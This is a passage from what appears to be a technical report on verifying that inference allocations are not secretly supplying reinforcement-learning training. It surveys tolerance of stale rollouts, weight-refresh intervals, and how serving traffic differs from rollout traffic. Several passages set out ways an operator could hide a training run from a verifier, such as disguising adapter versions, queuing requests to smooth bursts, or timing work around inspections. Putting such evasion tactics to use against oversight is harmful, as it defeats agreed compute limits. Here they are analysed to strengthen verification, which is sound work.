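| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

The old rollouts lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points with GRPO. With M2PO, accuracy was at most half a point lower than with GRPO and fresh rollouts. M2PO limits the average deviation across a batch instead of applying the same limits to every token. It squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and drops the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest is below 0.04. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of dropped tokens from 1.22 to 0.06 per cent.

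Zheng and colleagues also removed the limits. Training on old rollouts then did much better than ordinary GRPO for a time, sometimes matching on-policy training, before it collapsed. The old rollouts evidently contained enough information, but it was hard to use safely. The longest lag they report is 256, so the true limit on lag may be higher. However, each score comes from the best saved version of the model during its run, so runs that later got worse look better than they should. At a lag of 256, most of the four other published methods they tried on the Llama model broke down early. The only test outside mathematics was on competition programming, with a model of 1.5 billion weights, where M2PO was about as accurate as GRPO with fresh rollouts.

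Even short lags can hurt training without a correction designed for old rollouts. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and varied the maximum lag the trainer accepted, up to 8 steps. Larger limits slowed learning during the first 400 steps, most clearly at 8. This is compatible with the results for M2PO, since a run can learn slowly at first and still reach the same accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues made 4, 8 or 16 updates from each batch, also with an 8-billion-weight model. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell as the number of updates rose under all three training methods they tested. Their own correction, SIS, uses a random test to decide whether a token can be treated as coming from the current policy, and gives each accepted token a ratio of 1. SIS raised accuracy at every setting, but more updates per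 batch still lowered it.

The RLAX experiments are closer to industrial practice. Zhou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on problems from programming contests. Rollout workers loaded every sixteenth version of the weights, and the trainer accepted rollouts up to 32 steps old. The chance of solving a new problem within eight attempts rose by 12.8 per cent. When they lowered the acceptance limit to 16 steps, the reward rose by a similar amount per step, so accepting older rollouts had not visibly slowed learning. Very stale rollouts did slow learning in other experiments, which used a 3-billion-weight model and only ten training samples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that each workload needs its own trial.

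### Trading the interval against the learning rate

The number of steps a policy lags by is a poor measure of how far it has moved unless the size of the steps is also known. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They refreshed the rollout workers every 8, 16 or 32 steps, used four learning rates, and ran GRPO without a correction for staleness.

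| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 steps | Every 16 steps | Every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapse at step 32 | Collapse at step 32 | Collapse at step 32 |
| 0.0000005 | Collapse at step 64 | Collapse at step 64 | Collapse at step 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapse at step 160 | Collapse at step 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapse at step 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended roughly on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. In the table, every run with a product of 0.0000016 or less was stable, and every run with a product of 0.0000032 or more collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of steps before collapse depended only on the learning rate. A run with too long an interval could therefore improve for hundreds of steps before collapsing, and an operator could easily mistake it for a stable run during that time.

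By this rule, an operator who doubles the interval has to halve the learning rate. If the amount of learning depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, the run then needs twice as many steps to learn the same amount. For example, a run of 800 steps at a rate of 0.0000001 with a refresh every 16 steps has 50 refreshes, and so does a run of 1,600 steps at half the rate with a refresh every 32. With uncorrected GRPO, waiting longer would spread the same number of refreshes over more time and computation. Song and colleagues did not test this directly, and a correction such as M2PO may change it.

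The thresholds themselves don't carry over to other set-ups. The pattern in the Llama runs implies a collapse after 16 steps at Pan's learning rate of 0.000002. But Pan refreshed the rollout worker every 64 steps while training a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on school-level mathematics, and all three uncorrected GRPO runs ended at 74 to 78 per cent accuracy after 100 steps. Song and colleagues also found a different constant for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, which lasted twice as many steps as the Llama models before it collapsed.

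### How faults in the set-up distort the results

Pan set out to show that a new method handled old rollouts better than established methods. The first results supported this in every variant Pan tried, but a line-by-line check of the code and logs found several faults.

The most serious problem concerned the importance ratio. The training software compared the current policy's probabilities with those the trainer had recalculated at the start of the same step, instead of those from the version that had generated the rollouts. The ratio was therefore always 1, so clipping did not take effect in any of 21 runs. In all three runs with a refresh every 96 steps, accuracy rose to 73 or 74 per cent and then fell below 30. Pan had mistakenly recorded this as a failure of clipping.

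Pan compared these runs with truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by its probability ratio against the version that generated the rollout, capped at 2. At the same interval, the truncated importance sampling runs ended between 76 and 79 per cent, level with a variant of Pan's own method. At an interval of 64 steps, a second fault had given all three runs of truncated importance sampling the same order of training data. After Pan corrected the fault, the average lead of Pan's method fell to 0.9 points. The faulty queue described above caused a third apparent failure of truncated importance sampling.

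All three faults made established methods seem less tolerant of old rollouts than they are. A verifier who relied on such results would expect more frequent refreshes than a run needs, and might clear an allocation after not seeing them. The published studies that Pan checked compute the importance ratio against the right version, but readers cannot easily rule out the other two faults without the code and logs. Pan's corrected results come from a small model trained on easy problems for 100 steps, so at an interval of 96 steps the rollout worker received new weights only once.

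### Converting lag into time

The basic conversion is a multiplication:

longest refresh interval = tolerated lag × step time

In RLAX, the limit of 16 sets the interval between updates for rollout workers. It counts versions of the model, and the trainer produces one version per step. At an average of 45 seconds per step, the workers load new weights every 12 minutes. The limit of 32 sets how old a rollout may be when the trainer uses it, which is 24 minutes at the same speed. The main run lasted 12 hours and 48 minutes, or 1,024 steps at this speed, so it needed about 64 refreshes.

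The stricter setting, with both limits at 16, raised the step time to 75 seconds because the trainer and the rollout workers had to wait for each other more often. The workers still loaded every sixteenth version, so they updated once every 20 minutes, less often than under the looser limit on staleness.

A lag of 256 steps at 60 seconds per step allows 15,360 seconds, or about 4.3 hours, between updates. Sixty seconds is close to the time per iteration of LlamaRL's largest run. Sending a full copy of a trillion-weight model once per interval, at one byte per weight, would average only 65 MB/s. The interval depends on what counts as a step. Zheng and colleagues count every change of the weights as a step, and each of their iterations contains four. If an iteration takes 60 seconds, each step takes 15 seconds and the interval falls to 64 minutes.

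The formula gives an upper limit, because a rollout also ages while the worker generates it and while it waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues track these two parts of the lag separately. If a worker finishes each rollout with the weights it started with, both have to come out of the same allowance:

refresh interval = tolerated lag × step time − generation time − waiting time

In RLAX, the difference between the two limits leaves 16 steps, or 12 minutes, for generating, scoring and waiting. An operator can shorten the wait by discarding surplus rollouts, which leaves more of that time for the refresh interval. Li, Ling and colleagues built a system, PACE, that discards the rollouts most likely to be out of date, and discards more when the queue is long. On mathematics, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training, in which the trainer and the rollout workers take turns, with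 47.1 per cent less GPU time.

How an experiment produced its lag also matters. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, every rollout was 256 steps old, but each iteration's rollouts came from a newer version than the last. If an operator instead refreshed the inference weights every 256 steps, the lag would climb from zero to 255 between refreshes and average about 128, but all the rollouts in that period would come from a single version. Song and colleagues, Pan, and the experiments below on training in rounds test this second pattern, which is what a verifier of an inference allocation would encounter.

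### How long agent tasks change the interval

When generation is the slowest part of the loop, the step time follows from the number of rollouts the trainer needs and the number that the workers can generate at once:

step time = rollouts per step × time per rollout ÷ rollouts in progress at once

Tasks in which a model uses tools or repairs software can take a long time. Zheng and colleagues mention software-repair runs of more than 100 minutes, with over 80 rounds of interaction between the model and its test environment. Suppose each rollout takes 100 minutes and the trainer needs 512 rollouts per step. The table applies the two formulas, assuming finished rollouts don't have to wait.

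| Rollouts in progress | Step time | Refresh interval at a tolerated lag of 16 | At a tolerated lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 minutes | 25 hours | About 18 days |
| 5,120 | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 41 hours |

Adding rollout workers speeds up the run and shortens the interval between updates. At the smaller lag, the interval shrinks more than proportionally, because generating one rollout takes up ten of the sixteen steps. An operator who wants infrequent updates can accept a slower run, but one with many chips and a tight schedule has to send weights more often or use a method that tolerates more lag.

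Workers that load new weights mid-rollout, as in RollArt, are less constrained, since only the early part of the rollout comes from an old version. Li, Ling and colleagues point out that the new version may still assign that early text about the same probability as the old one did. PACE measures the change in probability and doesn't reject a long rollout merely because it spans several versions.

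Agent tasks may, however, tolerate fewer steps of lag. In the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, fewer tokens passed the SIS test when the model used a search tool than when it solved mathematics problems. They attribute this to larger shifts between versions when reasoning alternates with tool calls. Most of the measured tolerances come from mathematics, so applying them to agents could overestimate the interval between updates.

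### Training in rounds from a fixed version

An operator can also organise the whole run so that frequent refreshes are unnecessary. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, train in a few large rounds:

1. The rollout workers generate a very large set of rollouts from one fixed version of the policy.
2. The system scores them and stores the text with the probability of each token.
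3. The trainer takes 1,024 steps with the stored rollouts, while the version that generated them stays fixed.
4. The rollout workers load the resulting weights, and the next round begins.

A run of 4,096 steps then uses four versions of the model to generate rollouts, compared with 1,024 in standard GRPO with four steps per batch. The first version is the original model, so the rollout workers receive new weights only three times.

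The method, μ-GRPO, needs two changes to keep training stable. It relaxes clipping so that probability ratios can range from 0 to 5. It also drops any failed rollout that contains a token whose probability has fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. The current policy would hardly ever write such a token, and Tian and colleagues traced the collapse of their earlier runs to training on the text that came after these tokens.

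The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent, and the refresh intervals that follow from the total training times.

| Model | Standard GRPO | μ-GRPO, four rounds | Interval, standard | Interval, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 29.5 | 29.7 | 1.2 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.6 | 22.9 | 1.3 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.0 | 1.4 minutes | 4.5 hours |
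| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 66.1 | 68.6 | 3.6 minutes | 12.8 hours |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.3 | 48.2 | 3.4 minutes | 6.5 hours |

Accuracy fell in only one of the five models, by 2.1 points. On programming problems, standard GRPO raised accuracy from 8.2 to 39.3 per cent and μ-GRPO raised it to 38.6, so training in rounds achieved nearly all of the improvement. These runs used only four chips, which alternated between generating and training. A larger cluster would finish each round sooner, unless the operator also used a larger model or longer tasks.

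Tian and colleagues also varied the number of rounds for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model while keeping the total at 4,096 steps. Average accuracy was 47.3 per cent with eight rounds, 48.0 with four, 46.1 with two and 45.7 with one, which was 1.6 points below standard GRPO. With one round, the original model generates every rollout, so the rollout workers never load new weights. An inference allocation that supplied such a run would run an existing model unchanged throughout, and its records would show no weight refreshes.

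These results don't include this model's starting accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement remains with a single round. We also have reason to expect a single round to lose more of the improvement in longer runs. The original model rarely or never solves the hardest problems, and a trainer can't reinforce successes that don't appear in the rollouts. Later versions may solve some of those problems, but the trainer can reinforce those solutions only if the rollout workers load the later versions.

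### What waiting costs

With a suitable method, waiting longer between updates can save computation. Training in four rounds was on average 1.53 times as fast as standard GRPO. Part of this gain came from the shared chips no longer having to hold the trainer's data in memory during generation, which wouldn't help an operator with a separate inference allocation. But Tian and colleagues also ran the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with the trainer and the rollout workers on separate chips. Raising the maximum lag from 4 to 1,024 steps, with the μ-GRPO changes, shortened the run from 22.3 hours to 17.4, because the trainer spent 0.6 per cent of its time waiting for rollouts instead of 24.2 per cent. Accuracy was 47.7 per cent, compared with 47.9 at the shorter lag. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to adopt methods that tolerate long lags, so a long interval between updates needn't indicate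 an attempt at concealment.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and none with a lag above 256 used more than 8 billion. Most used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and the longest runs lasted a few thousand steps. Mixtures of experts, the design of many of the largest models, may be more sensitive to lag. Li, Li and colleagues trained one with 30 billion weights, and training with an ordinary method collapsed completely. They attribute the collapse to the trainer and the rollout workers sending the same token through different experts, which can happen even when both hold the same version of the weights. Corrections restored stability, but they did not test how much additional lag the model could then tolerate. Zhou and colleagues also observed that old and new versions of such models can use quite different experts, and left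 the problem for later work.

It is also unknown how much more training would recover a loss of one or two points. An operator who could make up the loss with 10 per cent more computation would have little reason to refresh often, but one who needed twice the computation might refresh often despite the risk of detection. Any figure for the lag a trillion-weight model can tolerate is extrapolated from models about thirty times smaller.

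## Recording how often ordinary serving loads weights

Ordinary serving machines load weights when they restart, when demand rises and when they switch between models. Some may do so more often than a rollout worker, so the number of loads is not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning. But nearly all of these loads reload a version that the allocation has held before, while a training run loads a long series of new versions, each almost identical to the one before it. A verifier should therefore count new versions instead of loads. Some legitimate activities also produce new versions, and one of them, training a product on its customers' use of it, is itself reinforcement learning.

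### Starting, restarting and scaling

A service with 50 replicas makes 50 full loads on its first day, all of the same version.

A machine that fails has to load the weights again. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the scheduler at Poolside, which trains coding models, handles failures. When part of a running job fails, the scheduler tries to restart it on the same machine, where the job's cached data may still be available. A serving job that restarts this way may recover its weights without using the network. If each machine in an allocation of 100 fails once every 100 days, the verifier sees about one reload a day and no new versions of the weights.

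Changes in demand can cause many more loads. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for one day of serving in February 2025. The service used 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. DeepSeek serves from all the machines by day and moves some to research and training at night. If the reduction lasted eight hours, the average implies that about 154 machines left the service and came back. Each would reload the model once a day, normally in the same version as the day before.

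Operators have a reason not to follow demand much more closely than this. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a day of requests to a Microsoft service. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average rate, but in one five-minute window the busiest second had 4.22 times the window's average. Starting a model takes tens of seconds, so an extra replica would be ready too late for such a burst. Providers therefore often keep enough replicas running for the peak, which leaves hardware idle. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of production requests to a model with 8 billion weights on eight H800s, the chips used on average 18.9 per cent of their computing capacity and 14.3 per cent of their memory. The test used one small model, so larger services may use their chips more fully.

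Faster loading would make frequent scaling more practical. *BLITZSCALE* (2024) describes a system that sends weights over the network to several new replicas at once and lets a replica start helping with requests before the whole model has arrived. It needs only a small, fixed number of stored copies, regardless of cluster size. Such scaling can happen many times a day without any weights crossing the border of the allocation, whereas each new version from an outside trainer must cross it at least once. A verifier who measures only at the border therefore misses most scaling traffic, which makes new versions easier to distinguish.

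### Several models on the same chips

A host that offers many models can't keep all the rarely used ones loaded. With "serverless" hosting, it loads a model when a request arrives and removes it when demand stops. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that stores models on each server's own drives and memory and sends requests to the servers that can start soonest. The system loads full models 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than standard software, and LoRA adapters 4.4 times faster. *Prism* (2025) lets several models share the memory of the same chips, and Alibaba's Aegaeon pools chips among many models.

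The faster the loading, the more often a host can afford to swap. Suppose a group of chips takes turns with ten models and swaps every two minutes. It makes 720 loads a day, while a rollout worker that refreshes every ten minutes makes 144. A count of loads would point to the wrong machine. The versions tell the two apart:

| | Loads per day | Different versions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chips taking turns with ten models | 720 | 10 |
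| One rollout worker, refreshing every ten minutes | 144 | 144 |
| Fifty rollout workers in the same run | 7,200 | 144 |

After the first day, the ten models add nothing new to the list, but the training run adds another 144 versions every day.

Customers' adapters complicate the count. A host can keep one large model loaded and swap in a small adapter for each customer. These swaps are repeats unless the customer has retrained the adapter. If 1,000 customers each upload a new adapter every week, the allocation receives about 143 new versions a day, or one every ten minutes, which is the same rate as the training run in the table.

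The verifier can still separate ordinary serving from training by counting new adapter versions for each customer. In this example, each customer gets one new version a week, while a training run on an adapter produces 144 a day in a single series. An operator could try to defeat the count by registering successive versions under different customers' names. To detect this, the verifier would need a way to establish that the adapters are nearly identical, which a list of names and dates wouldn't show.

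### Releases, trials and evaluations

New releases are the most obvious source of new versions, but they are usually rare. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other providers give users a new model only as part of a named release every few months, unlike Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI.

One release can add several entries to a verifier's list. Poolside converted its smaller model, Laguna XS.2, from 16-bit weights into three more compact formats. These are copies of the same model, but their stored numbers differ, so a verifier comparing hashes would count them as separate versions. However, these entries appear together, and the release adds no more after that.

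Before a release, an operator may try the new version on some users. Each trial adds one new version, and if it goes badly, the replicas reload a version they have already held. Even weekly trials would add only about 50 versions a year.

Successive products can come from the same base, so similarity to an earlier version isn't enough to identify a training run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Versions within a run, however, are much closer to each other than releases are likely to be. *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, by the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, gives an example in which a full copy of the weights was 1,024 GiB and the average delta update from one version to the next was 20.3 GiB, or 1.98 per cent of the full copy.

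The same example shows that a run may also send full copies at intervals. Over 50 steps, Fireworks AI moved about 94 per cent less data than if it had sent every version in full. Sending only delta updates would have cut the volume by 98 per cent, and the difference equals about two full copies. A verifier who looked only at size could mistake these copies for restarts.

Evaluation is harder to separate from training. Developers test a model during training, and these tests run on inference chips. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor moves GPUs to an evaluation service for each training step it wants to test and sends that step's weights there from the training cluster, across regions if necessary. Poolside schedules evaluations automatically for every training experiment. If a run takes a step every ten minutes and the developer tests every twentieth version, the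 evaluation machines receive about seven new, closely related versions a day.

Those machines may supply nothing to the trainer, but their weights still show that somebody is training the model, so the verifier can ask where and under what permission. The label "evaluation" also needs checking, because an evaluation produces scored attempts at tasks, just as a rollout worker does. An operator could send those attempts to the trainer while calling the work testing. A developer needs far fewer attempts to measure a model than to train it, so the number of chips and the amount of text they generate can help the verifier distinguish evaluation from training.

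### Products trained on live use

Cursor trains some of its models on what users do with them. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jain illustrates the training with a simple reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average:

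0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated.) Cursor has to deploy each new version to get rollouts from it. At the time, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the same approach for the much larger Composer model. One cycle goes like this:

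1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens from its use.
2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The trainer computes the changes and produces a new version.
4. Cursor tests that version for signs that it has become worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes into service and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Every serving machine in this arrangement is also a rollout worker, because the answers it gives customers are used to train the model, so there is no separate stream of rollouts for a verifier to find.

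The intervals are longer than in training on simulated tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with engineers from both companies, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI says a training step for Composer 2 takes five to fifteen minutes.

| Training | Time between versions | New versions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, simulated tasks | 5–15 minutes | 96–288 |
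| Tab, live use | 1.5–2 hours | 12–16 |
| Composer, live use | About 5 hours at the fastest | Up to about 5 |

Ordinary releases come far less often than every five hours, but slow reinforcement learning can update weights at that rate. Alibaba's production run took up to an hour and a half per iteration, and training in four rounds from fixed versions needed new weights every 3.1 to 12.8 hours. Timing therefore can't distinguish between a product that learns from its users and a slow training run that someone is concealing.

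Live training can go a long time between weight updates without using a method that tolerates old rollouts. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that the live training is fully on-policy and takes very large steps. As a result, chips sit idle for long periods. Jackson and colleagues avoid older data partly because it would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

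A verifier who flags such a service hasn't raised a false alarm. The allocation really is supplying rollouts, and the remaining question is whether the agreement allows it. Live training could reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Composer 2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. Suppose the trainer processes 2 billion tokens per cycle, at 6 FLOP per weight and token:

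6 × 32 billion × 2 billion = 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per cycle

At 4.8 cycles a day, the total passes 10²³ after about 54 days. Cursor's trainer may use a different number of tokens, and the result assumes that all the cycles count as one run. If each new version counted as a separate run, an operator could keep training indefinitely while staying below the ceiling, so the agreement needs to define what counts as one run.

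An operator could also hide a different training run by mixing its own training tasks with genuine customers' requests and attributing every weight refresh to live training. The weights wouldn't reveal the mixture, but the pattern of requests might.

Any threshold based on today's intervals may soon be out of date. Cassano says that Cursor is trying to shorten the cycle for now, but will have to lengthen it later as the model takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain that users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but may return only every few hours once agents work in the background. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would replace one series of new versions with several slower series.

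An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting how often an operator may deploy new versions. Going by Jain's description, most providers could accept a limit of one new version a month without changing their practice. Cursor would have to change its present method, and the rule would need an exception for occasional urgent corrections.

### One fleet for several uses

Customer serving and training may share machines even when they don't share requests. Poolside uses one inference library, Atlas, for customers, internal users, evaluations and rollouts. Its control software can start a new deployment in seconds and directs traffic across the fleet. The rollouts also use the same tools and text formats as the product. So neither the software on a machine nor the format of its requests is good evidence of what the machine is for.

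How often a machine loads new weights is better evidence than the software it runs. During reinforcement learning for the Laguna models, the trainer sent new weights to the rollout workers every two steps. Each worker held 16-bit weights, so a full copy was about 452 GB for the larger model and 67 GB for the smaller one. A customer deployment can keep the same released version throughout. A verifier can't tell from shared software whether a particular chip has done both jobs. Any machine that the control software can reassign within seconds therefore needs its own record of which versions it loaded and when, because an average over the fleet would mix the two uses.

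Poolside's trainer and inference fleet also share a very fast network. Limits on outside bandwidth would rule out that network, but Cursor's arrangement could work under them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a trainer that uploads a delta update to cloud storage after every step. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe download the update and never connect directly to the training cluster.

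Some of those rollouts ran on machines that normally served customers. Cassano says that when few people were using the previous model, Composer 1.5, Cursor took some of that model's GPUs to speed up the training of Composer 2. A machine that spent eight hours a night this way and refreshed its weights every ten minutes would receive 48 new versions, then reload Composer 1.5 in the morning. A verifier who inspected it at noon every day would find the same version each time. Daytime inspections could also miss updates on DeepSeek's machines, if the research they do at night includes generating rollouts.

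The Composer accounts also differ on the size of each update. The technical report gives "a handful of gigabytes" for the model of about a trillion weights. Dzhulgakov describes an update perhaps 20 times smaller than the full terabyte, which would be about 50 GB, and the example from Fireworks AI lies between the two. Number formats and compression may explain the difference. A filter that looks only for delta updates of one expected size could miss most of this range.

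ROSE, the system built by Gao and colleagues, avoids switching between uses by keeping the customers' model and the policy in the memory of the same chips. It gives customers' requests priority. In tests with models of 8 and 32 billion weights, it borrowed capacity on 16 to 64 serving GPUs. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as with a fixed set of machines, and customers' response times stayed within their limits. The customers' model can stay unchanged while the policy is updated repeatedly. A verifier therefore has to account for all the weights in a chip's memory, including those of models that don't serve customers.

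The operator may not be the one doing the training. Fireworks AI offers to generate rollouts for customers who run their own trainers and send weight updates, typically about 2 per cent of the model, through an API. Such a host could truthfully declare that it trains nothing, even though its allocation is part of a training run, so the declaration also has to cover what customers do with the generated text.

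### The causes side by side

Sizes in the table are for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, unless the entry gives another basis.

| Cause of loading | How often | Size | Where the weights come from | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | Once per replica | 1 TB | Outside, then copies within the cluster | One |
| Restart after a fault | After each fault | 1 TB | The same machine or cluster storage | None |
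| Scaling with demand | About daily for machines that leave at night; more often with fast loading | 1 TB | Cluster storage or another replica | None |
| Several models sharing chips | Possibly hundreds of times a day | A full copy of each model | The machine's own drives or memory | None after each model's first load |
| Customers' adapters | Possibly many swaps a day; new ones when a customer retrains | About 0.2 to 20 GB in the earlier examples | Customers' uploads, then local storage | Many, in separate slow series |
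| New release | Every few months for most providers | 1 TB | Outside | One, or a few in different formats |
| Trial of two versions | Once per trial | 1 TB | Outside | One; going back repeats an old version |
| Evaluation during training | At the steps the developer chooses to test | Full copy or delta update | The trainer | A series with gaps |
| Training on live use | Every 1.5 to 5 hours at Cursor | Full copy or delta update | The trainer | A steady series |
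| Rollouts on simulated tasks | Every 5 to 15 minutes for Composer 2; every two steps for Laguna | A few GB to about 50 GB for Composer 2; 67 or 452 GB for Laguna | The trainer | A steady series |

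## Comparing the requests and batches of training and serving

Evaluation and live training can regularly load new model versions onto an allocation, just as rollouts on simulated tasks do. A verifier may therefore also examine the requests that the chips process. A trainer requests many randomly sampled answers to the same prompt, often in large batches, and nobody waits for any single answer. Customers' requests seldom combine these features, but some legitimate jobs do. Generating synthetic training data can involve the same requests as reinforcement learning, in which case only the changing weights distinguish the two.

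### What a trainer asks for

Suppose a trainer uses 512 prompts per step and wants 16 rollouts of each. The rollout workers then have to generate 512 × 16 = 8,192 sequences per trainer step. If the prompts average 250 tokens and the rollouts 5,000, one step involves:

- 8,192 × 250 = 2.05 million prompt tokens, of which only 512 × 250 = 128,000 are distinct
- 8,192 × 5,000 = 41 million generated tokens

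Published runs can be much smaller. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 256 sequences per step.

Group comparison, as in GRPO, requires this repetition, but a rollout worker can process the prompt once, keep the results in its KV cache and reuse them for the other 15 rollouts. In the example, about 94 per cent of the prompt tokens could come from the cache if the software sends all 16 rollouts to the same replica.

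The 16 rollouts also have to differ, since a group with equal scores gives no training signal. The software therefore draws each token at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. At a temperature setting of 1, it draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues used 0.8. Chat services also draw tokens at random, so the setting is little evidence of training unless the prompts also repeat.

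A rollout worker may return the probability of every token along with the text, which few chat users need. But the absence of these probabilities from an allocation's logs doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, because some trainers, such as RLAX, recalculate them.

The operator can also let requests queue and fill each chip's memory with sequences, whereas a chat service keeps capacity free for peaks in demand.

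Finally, rollouts usually share one length limit. Zhou and colleagues set it at 16,384 tokens, and in several ordinary runs the rollouts suddenly grew longer late in training until all of them hit the limit. Thousands of answers with exactly the same length would be unusual in a service that handles customer requests.

### How a batch thins out

In a synchronous run, the 8,192 sequences start together and finish at very different times. Sheng and colleagues report that in some mathematics and coding tasks the 99th percentile of rollout length is ten times the median. Suppose the median is 3,000 tokens, each sequence grows by 50 tokens a second, and 64 replicas share the work:

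1. At the start, each replica has 128 sequences in progress.
2. After one minute, half the rollouts have finished and each replica has about 64 left.
3. After ten minutes, 82 rollouts remain, or little more than one per replica.
4. If the limit is 32,768 tokens, the last rollout ends after about 11 minutes.
5. The rollout workers pause to load new weights, and the next 8,192 sequences start.

The long tail wastes a lot of capacity. Sheng and colleagues found that generating a token for fewer than eight sequences takes nearly as long as generating one for 64, so a replica with only a few unfinished sequences produces far fewer tokens per second than usual. Generation took up to 83.1 per cent of total time in the reasoning tasks they examined. If rollout workers on separate chips waited for the trainer at every step, they would be idle for at least the remaining 16.9 per cent.

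Response lengths and turn counts in agent tasks also have long tails. Gao and colleagues found that in every step of Alibaba's production run, the longest response was more than five times the mean length, and the ratio peaked at nine. The largest number of turns with the test environment stayed above 40 times the mean.

Developers want to get rid of this idle time, and in doing so they also remove the rhythm that a verifier might look for. APRIL uses partial rollouts:

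1. The system requests 512 rollouts although the trainer needs only 256.
2. When 256 have finished, it stops the rest and stores the unfinished text.
3. The trainer uses the finished rollouts to produce new weights.
4. The rollout workers load these weights and continue the stored rollouts before starting new ones.

The workers therefore stay busy until the stop. Zhou and colleagues measured an average gain of 22.5 per cent in tokens generated per second, with no general loss of accuracy. About 40 per cent of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts begun under an earlier version of the weights, and no rollout spanned more than five versions.

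Partial rollouts leave a different trace in the request log. Hundreds of requests stop unfinished at the same moment, and each may return after the weight update with a prompt made up of the original prompt and the partial answer. A chat program also resends earlier text at every turn, but it adds a new user message, which a resumed rollout lacks.

Other systems avoid stopping all replicas at once. Laminar moves the last few unfinished sequences from several replicas onto one, so the others can load new weights and start new rollouts. RollArt moves each rollout through generation and scoring independently. In Alibaba's production run, the trainer spent up to 62 per cent of an iteration waiting for rollouts. An inference allocation supplying rollouts to such a run could have a nearly constant load, so a verifier can't rule out reinforcement learning just because the load doesn't rise and fall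 with each batch.

### What real serving looks like

Several companies and universities have published traces of real serving, which log when requests arrived and how long they were. These traces show how much ordinary traffic already resembles rollouts.

People's habits shape much of the timing of serving requests. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang et al., 2024) covers 213 days of requests to a regional provider of OpenAI's models with over 3,000 users. Chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night and at weekends. API requests, over 90% of the total, arrived in irregular bursts, and Wang and colleagues suspect that software sent them automatically. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li et al., 2025) covers 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service, which peaked in the afternoon and were lowest in the early morning.

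Serving load often follows a daily cycle, but not always. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports no pronounced daily cycle in 1.48 billion requests to a global platform, whose users are spread across time zones. A flat load around the clock is therefore weak evidence of training.

Short bursts are more useful for detecting a synchronous run. On the FineServe platform, the busiest 5 per cent of seconds carried up to 18 per cent of an hour's requests. In the example above, a trainer would submit all its requests in about five bursts an hour. If each burst lasted ten seconds, all the requests would arrive in 1.4 per cent of the hour. An operator can hide these bursts by releasing the requests gradually from a queue. An asynchronous system also spreads out its requests, because it starts a new rollout whenever an old one ends.

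Lengths vary so much between uses that no single threshold works. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, logged 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models, and the table shows averages calculated from their totals. *AGFT* (2025) reports hourly averages for Microsoft's Azure service over a week in May 2024. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for Azure's coding traffic and for OpenThoughts, a set of hard questions that lead models to reason at length. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded 43 developers' use of two coding agents, models that write and test software with little supervision.

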